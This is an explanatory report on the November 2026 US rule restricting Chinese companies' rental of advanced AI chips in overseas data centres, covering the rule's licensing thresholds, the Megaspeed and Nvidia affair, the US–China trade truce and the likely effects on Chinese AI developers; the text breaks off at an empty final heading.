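# China's response to the November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

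## Chip controls and the US–China trade truce before November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts Chinese companies from renting advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's export controls and most of its trade retaliation, said the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, Stanciuc reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026). On 19 November Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). MOFCOM had earlier paused its ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States, and on 24 November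 it extended the pause until 27 January 2027, Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). By then it had not announced any countermeasures against the chip rule.

Advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, are data-centre processors powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Renting them is a form of remote access. The customer sends programs and data over a network to a data centre, which runs the programs on its chips and sends back the results, so the customer never owns or receives a chip. US controls had long governed who could receive the chips but had mostly not restricted renting them.

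### US chip controls from 2022 to mid-2026

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs improve. Each round of adjustment requires an enormous number of multiplications, which a suitable processor can do at the same time, and developers spread the work over thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users also requires chips. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute". A company with weaker chips can partly compensate by using more of them, but it then pays more for electricity and loses time while the chips exchange data.

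In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to ship the most powerful chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse. Nvidia designed slower versions for its Chinese customers. A year later BIS changed the thresholds to cover those too. Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H200 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 threshold for the strictest controls was 4,800.

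These controls apply to the physical chip. A Malaysian company that bought H100s could not simply resell them to a buyer in Shanghai, because US law covers re-exports from third countries as well as direct shipments. But when an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia, no chip crosses a border. When Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend the controls to remote access, he told Congress that China could "access our tech through the cloud" (quoted in Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The House passed the bill, but it had not become law by the time the Commerce Department acted. Until then, Stanciuc notes, the law allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's top processors by the hour in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere.

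A regulation that the Biden administration issued in its last days might have narrowed this route by limiting how many chips reached such countries. It required licences for chip exports to much of the world. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation and would replace it, but left it formally in place until 16 November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

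The US loosened its policy on chips delivered to China itself. Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each license application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast it can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's competing MI325X are below both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is not, with a TPP of about 36,000 for the B200.

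The conditions are heavy:

- The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and that making the chips will not take capacity at foundries (factories that make chips designed by other companies) away from American buyers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If those customers had received 400,000 units, the ceiling for China and Macau together would be 200,000.
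- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment before it leaves, though it may do so by sampling.
- The buyer has to screen its own remote customers, and the exporter has to list any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. Licences were still discretionary, so BIS could refuse one to an exporter that met every condition.

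The January rule therefore already addressed remote access, but only as a condition on chips going to China and Macau. It did not stop a data centre in Johor or Bangkok that already had its chips from renting them to a Chinese client. It also kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so an exporter might get a licence to send H200s to a firm in Beijing but was unlikely to get one for the same firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. In May 2026 Washington moved to close what Stanciuc calls "a related loophole" involving Chinese firms' overseas units.

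As a result, by the summer Chinese companies could seek H200-class chips for use at home, under a cap and subject to approval, but could hardly obtain advanced chips for their own facilities abroad. Renting chips in someone else's data centre required no US licence and was the main lawful way to use chips too powerful to qualify under the January rule.

### The trade truce

The chip controls existed alongside a wider trade conflict that both governments had agreed to suspend. In the spring of 2025 each had raised tariffs on the other's goods above 100 per cent. That autumn the dispute spread to export controls. BIS extended the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence, to any company at least half owned by a listed one. MOFCOM announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics.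 Trump and Xi agreed to the truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025.

Under the original terms, the United States halved the 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade, kept a further tariff increase on hold, and suspended the Entity List extension for a year. China suspended the new rare-earth controls for a year and lifted retaliatory tariffs on American farm goods. Both sides stopped charging special port fees on each other's ships. In November 2025 MOFCOM also paused the mineral ban it would extend a year later. The truce did not change the American controls on advanced AI chips.

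Two summits in 2026 preserved the truce but settled little. Trump paid a state visit to Beijing in May, and the two presidents agreed to describe the relationship as "constructive strategic stability". Xi came to Washington on 24 September. Kok and Lim (2026), in *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win*, report little progress at that summit on China's main concerns: the United States did not declare opposition to Taiwanese independence, as Beijing had been pressing it to do, and raised no prospect of easing its semiconductor controls. Xi said that competition between the two countries should be "kept within bounds".

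The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The two sides extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, although China had reportedly wanted it to last until the end of Trump's term in 2029. Hoo Tiang Boon, a specialist in US–China relations at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and Lim that the Chinese side would be disappointed. He thought Beijing wanted to get through Trump's term with as little damage as possible, and that by stability it meant knowing roughly what to expect from Washington. He also noted that the friendly May summit had not stopped new American restrictions. In July the US communications regulator had banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots on security grounds.

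Jia Qingguo of Peking University was more positive. He argued that China had never expected drastic changes and that the exchange of hospitality was itself "something concrete". Huang Chin-Hao of the National University of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School thought Washington might make the truce more permanent, but would probably want better access to rare earths in return. All of them spoke in September. The truce had eight weeks left when the Commerce Department issued its rule in November.

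### Nvidia and Megaspeed

A scandal involving Nvidia and its customer Megaspeed International strongly influenced the timing of the rule. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including to Chinese companies. The rentals were lawful, but US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted the chips themselves to China, which would violate the export controls.

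Megaspeed began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who later served as Megaspeed's chief executive. Megaspeed's total assets grew roughly 90-fold between the end of 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited in the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

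In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) wrote that Commerce had opened the American investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which remained open. The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announces no charges against the company.

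Singapore began its own inquiry in February 2025. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs describes the suspected offences as false declarations in the purchase of servers and says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The authorities suspected that servers declared for Malaysia might have gone on to another destination. Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. The Straits Times reported in *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) that police warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and that Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

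Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia also maintained that investigators had "debunked" the diversion claims. The Malaysian ministry contradicted part of Megaspeed's account on 13 November, stating that it had never cleared the company or its Malaysian affiliate and was checking with customs whether their chips had left the country, as AsiaOne reported in *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), and on 15 November repeated that its business was "legitimate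 and lawful".

The separate espionage allegation rests on much thinner public evidence. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. Reuters could not verify the claim. In its report, carried by The Straits Times, two sources described her as probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and Beijing rejected the allegation.

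The case reached Nvidia's leadership through her relationship with Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who is not related to her. He acknowledged the relationship to Nvidia, which opened an investigation on 8 November and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. He resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November. Chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Huang had been the industry's best-known critic of chip controls. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the revelations had cast doubt on the case for selling chips to China and that policy was moving towards tighter controls.

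Attention quickly turned to the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). He explained the delay by saying "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026). Trump treated the quarrel as a difference over China policy, in which one side wanted to be friendly with Beijing and the other wanted "a blowup". He said he had no plans to replace Lutnick.

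Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List a week after issuing the remote-access rule. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but the listing contains no finding that diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The department indicated on 16 November that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed its release, AsiaOne reported.

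## What the US remote-access rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes four changes to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern American exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Suppliers now need a licence for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. They need a separate licence for advanced chips going to any of five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. Foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden regulation that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

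### The licence for data centres

The main control is a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. It is an end-use control, so the licence requirement depends on how the goods will be used as well as where they are going. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre in any country will use it to supply a significant volume of compute to a company from the listed countries. An American supplier can ship H100s to a data centre in Germany without a licence if the tenants are German carmakers, but needs one if it knows that the operator will rent a large block of them to a company in Hangzhou. Whoever supplies the chips or runs the data centre must apply for the licence, not the Chinese customer.

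Under the regulations, a supplier has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the supplier consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out, so a server vendor cannot protect itself by not asking who the tenants are. BIS also expects data centres, foreign foundries and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and those customers' direct and indirect owners. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users.

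Those countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. It therefore covers a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary, even if all the subsidiary's staff and servers are in Singapore, but not the Shanghai office of a French bank with its headquarters in Paris. A start-up with no parent company whose Chinese founders have moved its head office to Singapore is a harder case. Its headquarters are outside the listed countries, but a careful supplier would still have to find out who owns and controls it.

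Indirect access also counts towards the threshold, such as when a Malaysian data centre leases chips to a reseller in Singapore that sublets them to a developer in Shenzhen. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and signs a large Chinese client two years later, its owner or operator then needs a licence. The requirement applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

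The control covers the chips, the servers and circuit boards that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. US export law often exempts foreign-made products if American content makes up a small enough share of their value. Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply here, so a covered chip remains covered inside a server assembled by a Taiwanese company. The rule also keeps an older provision that extends American jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with US technology. Without it, most Nvidia processors would fall outside the controls, because Nvidia has them made in Taiwan.

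Officials will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. On paper this is milder than the policy for a Chinese company that wants chips for its own facility abroad, where that presumption still applies.

### How many chips the threshold allows

A volume of compute is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS set out the formula for a single chip in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

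TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two separate operations, so the speed they advertise is twice the MacTOPS figure.

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but this assumes that half the numbers in one of the inputs are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut, which is half the advertised figure, so the H100's TPP is 15,832, the same as the H200's.

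BIS instructs licence applicants to calculate the aggregate by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the copy of its instructions on the website CustomsMobile. Dividing 12,000,000 by the TPP of one chip therefore gives roughly the number of chips a data centre can rent to Chinese customers before it needs a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chip at the 2023 threshold for the strictest controls | 4,800 | 2,500 |
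| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 758 |
| Chip at the limit for case-by-case sales to China | 21,000 | about 571 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

A standard server holds eight H100s, so 758 H100s fill about 95 servers. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in cabinets of 72, and five of those cabinets would exceed the limit. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, each faster generation of chips will reduce the number permitted.

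These are small numbers for AI training. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,384 H100s, about 22 times the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for economical training, used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model later that year. The H800, one of the versions that Nvidia slowed down for China, had weaker connections between chips than the H100 but the same TPP, so DeepSeek's cluster was about 2.7 times the threshold. The company put the full training at roughly 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. The same work would take about five months on 758 H100s, if each chip ran at the same speed. A Chinese company below the threshold could therefore still slowly repeat a good training run from 2024, but it would be far below the scale of today's leading developers.

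To stop customers from staying under the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of several places, BIS applies the threshold to "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so spreading a training run over several sites would probably link them under the rule. Running a finished model is easier to divide among unconnected operators, because each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users.

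The rule's introduction is less clear about how to count several customers. BIS refers in one place to compute for "an entity" from a listed country, and in another to compute for "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese clients with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold if it applies to their combined compute, but none would come close if it applies to each client separately. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping compute for customers from listed countries separate from the rest. They expect the threshold and how compute is added up to be key subjects of industry comments.

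Commercial recommender systems are exempt, whatever their size. These programs choose which products, videos or posts an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS judged that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption matters to China's large internet companies, but it is difficult to apply because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models. A company could rent 2,000 H100s to recommend clothes during the day and train a language model on them at night. To be sure the exemption applied, the data centre would need to know what its customer's programs were doing, which cloud providers do not normally check.

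### Licences for five countries

The second control depends on the destination. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips might reach buyers who are barred from having them under US law. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

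Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided that the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can thus keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for a licence and wait. The exclusion covers only the destination licence, so § 744.24 would still apply if the American company rented more than 12,000,000 TPP of those chips to a Chinese customer.

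For Chinese companies, the two controls reinforce each other. A local operator in one of the five countries must now submit its plans to American officials even if it has no Chinese clients yet. Those officials can ask about its likely customers before any chips arrive, when refusing a licence is much easier than recovering chips later.

### Foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

The third change concerns foundries and the packagers that assemble finished silicon into usable components. A foundry cannot always tell what a customer will do with a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

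A manufacturer can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. For other designers, the 2025 rule also accepted confirmation from the foundry or an approved packager that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, far below the H100's 80 billion. The new rule removes some of these options for designers that are located in countries where AI chip exports require a licence, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered there. It therefore affects Chinese firms that have chips made abroad, and potentially designers in places like Singapore and Malaysia.

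The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, loosens controls. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, introduced a tiered system of worldwide licences and a control on the weights (the numerical settings of a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. BIS has now removed both. It has restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries that it considers security risks, but exporters can again send advanced chips to most other places without a licence unless the new end-use control applies. The Trump administration has replaced a limit on how many chips countries could have with closer scrutiny of a few countries and of who uses the chips.

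### Dates

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which binds companies before the public has had a chance to comment. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice, Johnson reports. The main dates are:

- 16 November 2026: BIS releases the text.
- 19 November 2026: the rule appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, and takes effect.
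- 19 January 2027: the comment period ends. The sixtieth day falls on a public holiday, so the deadline is a day later.
- 17 February 2027: the 90 days for existing providers end.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule came out must obtain a licence by the February date if they want to continue. BIS also allows 30 days, under certain conditions, for shipments that were already on their way. The trade truce is due to expire on 10 January, before either the comment period or the 90 days run out, so the two governments could still be negotiating over the truce while existing Chinese rentals continue. BIS can amend an interim final rule in response to comments.

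### Authorship and justification

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually say that someone else wrote their regulations. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan.

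An earlier report in The Information, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, gives Commerce a larger role. It cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was finalising a remote-access rule, and added that the move could help Commerce answer its critics. Both accounts could be true if Commerce had a draft and the others rewrote it, but the press release doesn't mention this. The release's wording does show that Commerce wanted the public to know who was responsible, at a time when the Treasury Secretary was blaming the department for the delay over Megaspeed.

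Throughout the rule and in the title of its press release, "Super Intelligence" means ordinary AI. Researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. A footnote attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an advanced AI chip, and the rule contains no separate test of how intelligent a model is. In October, the State Department ordered the same wording for all its official communications, according to a headline on Nextgov, which published *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026).

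The US government argues that remote access defeats the purpose of the older controls. In its view, a Chinese company that may not receive an H100 should not be able to get the same computing power from an H100 in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule's introduction. It argues that advanced models could support Chinese military and intelligence work, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, sabotaging computer systems and spreading disinformation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

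The security argument for the rule concerns military use, but the licence requirement covers civilian use too. A supplier would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group for analysing scans, just as it would to rent them to a weapons laboratory. BIS reasons that the same computing power can serve either purpose. Case-by-case review lets officials treat the two differently, though BIS has set no public limit on how strict they may be.

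### Doubts about past rentals and enforcement

Lawyers have focused on what the rule implies about the years before it. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The firm concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" the old position but does not overturn it entirely.

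In guidance of May 2025, BIS had already qualified that position by warning that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese parties, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial rentals. In the new rule, BIS makes what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. The firm advises operators to consider their enforcement risk. A company that relied on the published opinions to build a data centre for Chinese tenants in 2024 has much to lose if officials now maintain that it needed a licence all along.

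The 90-day deadline may also be hard to enforce under BIS's existing powers, which cover exports, re-exports and transfers. A data centre that has had its chips and its Chinese client since 2024 is not obviously doing any of these, because the chips are not moving and their use has not changed. This may be why BIS warns operators who miss the deadline that they will "face future export restrictions" instead of declaring the service illegal. That is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year or two, but a weaker one to an operator that plans no further purchases.

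Congress had been working on a broader power. Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled goods. Many people saw a gap in the agency's existing authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill could also cover data centres in the United States, since one of its aims, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, is to bring some foreign access to American-hosted compute under export control. The new rule appears not to cover such access, because chips that an American company buys and keeps at home are never exported, re-exported or transferred abroad.

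The rule is hard to enforce even where the law is clear. Before it came out, the Institute for Security and Technology called cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls and expected that closing it would require identity checks on customers, like those banks carry out. BIS now requires such checks, but the companies responsible for them lose revenue when they turn customers away. A Chinese developer can rent through a chain of resellers, each registered in a different country, and the data centre may know only the reseller it deals with directly. The number of chips a tenant uses can also change from hour to hour without any customs inspection.

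Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises further questions about BIS's capacity to enforce the rule, the cost of complying with it and the choice of countries. An operator that loses Chinese business in Malaysia could look for a site outside the five countries, where importing the chips requires no licence in advance. The end-use control would still apply there, but American officials would have less warning.

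The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also needs help from governments that may not share its aims. Singapore, for example, does not enforce unilateral American controls. BIS says it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and threatens their countries with restrictions on exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the US export control system. The companies involved could face Entity List designations or temporary export bans.

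## What Chinese AI companies stand to lose

If BIS can enforce the rule, Chinese companies will lose much of the computing power they use to train new AI models. Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, 2026). Services for users in China are less exposed, because many Chinese developers train their models abroad but run them at home.

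### The Institute for Progress estimates

The most widely cited figures come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In October 2026 it forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

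IFP added up the compute from chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It measured this compute in H100 equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The totals below come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from those totals.

| Source of compute | 2026 (H100 equivalents) | End of 2027 (H100 equivalents) |
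|---|---|---|
| Rented overseas | 1.0 million (22%) | 2.8 million (32%) |
| Everything else | 3.6 million (78%) | 6.0 million (68%) |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

The "nearly a third" figure is therefore a forecast for 2027. IFP's share for 2026 is closer to a fifth, below Wang's 30 per cent. Rentals make up a larger share of China's expected growth than of its present supply. IFP expected them to provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies would add in 2027. If all the rentals disappeared and nothing else changed, China's compute would still grow by about 30 per cent that year, instead of nearly doubling.

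Other sources of chips have also become less certain. IFP expected American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of China's compute in 2027, or about 5.7 million H100 equivalents. If all rented and smuggled chips were American designs, they would make up about 3.4 million of these, and Chinese companies would have obtained the other 2.3 million legally. But Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it holds some export licences, and Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. China's total could therefore fall below 6 million H100 equivalents, although BIS may license some rentals and fail to detect others.

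All these figures are uncertain. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated about 2.7 million H100 equivalents by tallying chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access. They write that they would be "shocked" if their figure were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies use remotely and because smugglers hide their business. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and arrived at 2.8 million. He already knew the first result, so the close match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

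In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would have been about a third of China's compute. IFP's forecast implies a similar number of smuggled chips, about 620,000, which is 7 per cent of 8.8 million. The share is smaller because IFP expects the total to grow so quickly. If Epoch AI's median is right, however, IFP's forecast allows for little or no smuggling after 2025.

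IFP used its findings to argue for tighter limits on overseas cloud access, smuggling and legal chip sales. BIS adopted a version of the cloud access limits within weeks.

### Which companies rent abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Its researchers think Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but have much less information about this. They suspect the companies prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

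Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, agreed to lease 100,000 graphics processing units (the type of chip Nvidia makes) in Southeast Asia from Oracle. ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking similar deals, according to China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). The data centres offer Nvidia's latest processors, such as the B300. Even if Tencent's 100,000 chips were all older H100s, they would exceed the new rule's threshold about 130 times over. Oracle would therefore need a licence to keep serving Tencent, even though it is American.

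Chinese companies could not replace deals of this size by buying chips. US licences for the H200 reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Rentals had no such cap and included the more powerful Blackwell chips.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is the best-known case among the start-ups. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and came close to the best American models in several tests. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 processors in Thailand to get around export controls. He also accused it of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's top model, which means training on that model's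 outputs. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that it opposed turning technology and trade into political tools. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the business magazine Caijing republished by Wallstreetcn, describes the dispute.

If Moonshot did rent the Thai cluster, the rental was probably lawful at the time. Caijing listed three things that could have made such a deal illegal: a customer already under US sanctions or on the Entity List, a shell company that hid the real customer, and the physical transfer of the chips to China. Kimi K3 still drew official attention to lawful rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August BIS was examining how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips abroad.

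Contracted data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Structure Research figures cited by Wallstreetcn. This growth gives some idea of the wider market. Chinese AI developers are only some of the customers.

### What the companies told investors

Tencent held an earnings call on 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future generation of Hunyuan, the company's AI model, could take longer to develop because of the restrictions. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. He added that companies would have less advanced compute regardless of when they had begun leasing or building capacity abroad, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Tencent's deal with Oracle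 would therefore give it little protection after the 90 days for existing providers, unless Oracle gets a licence.

Alibaba was still assessing the rule's effects, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Alibaba was not short of money or demand. Revenue from its AI cloud and compute services had risen 53 per cent in a year, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) for the July–September quarter. Its capital spending had risen 60 per cent, to 50.5 billion yuan. Before the rule, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were on course to more than double their combined capital spending to around $104 billion in 2026, China Money Network reported. The rule makes it harder to spend that money on the most powerful chips.

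Lenders and suppliers also reacted within days. Bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to Kok and colleagues. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the Malaysian bank Maybank, told them that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. He expected model development and launches to "slow down significantly" and the effects to worsen over the following months. The paused loan and suspended deliveries are firmer evidence of disruption than the executives' warnings, which concerned plans that might still change.

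### Training new models

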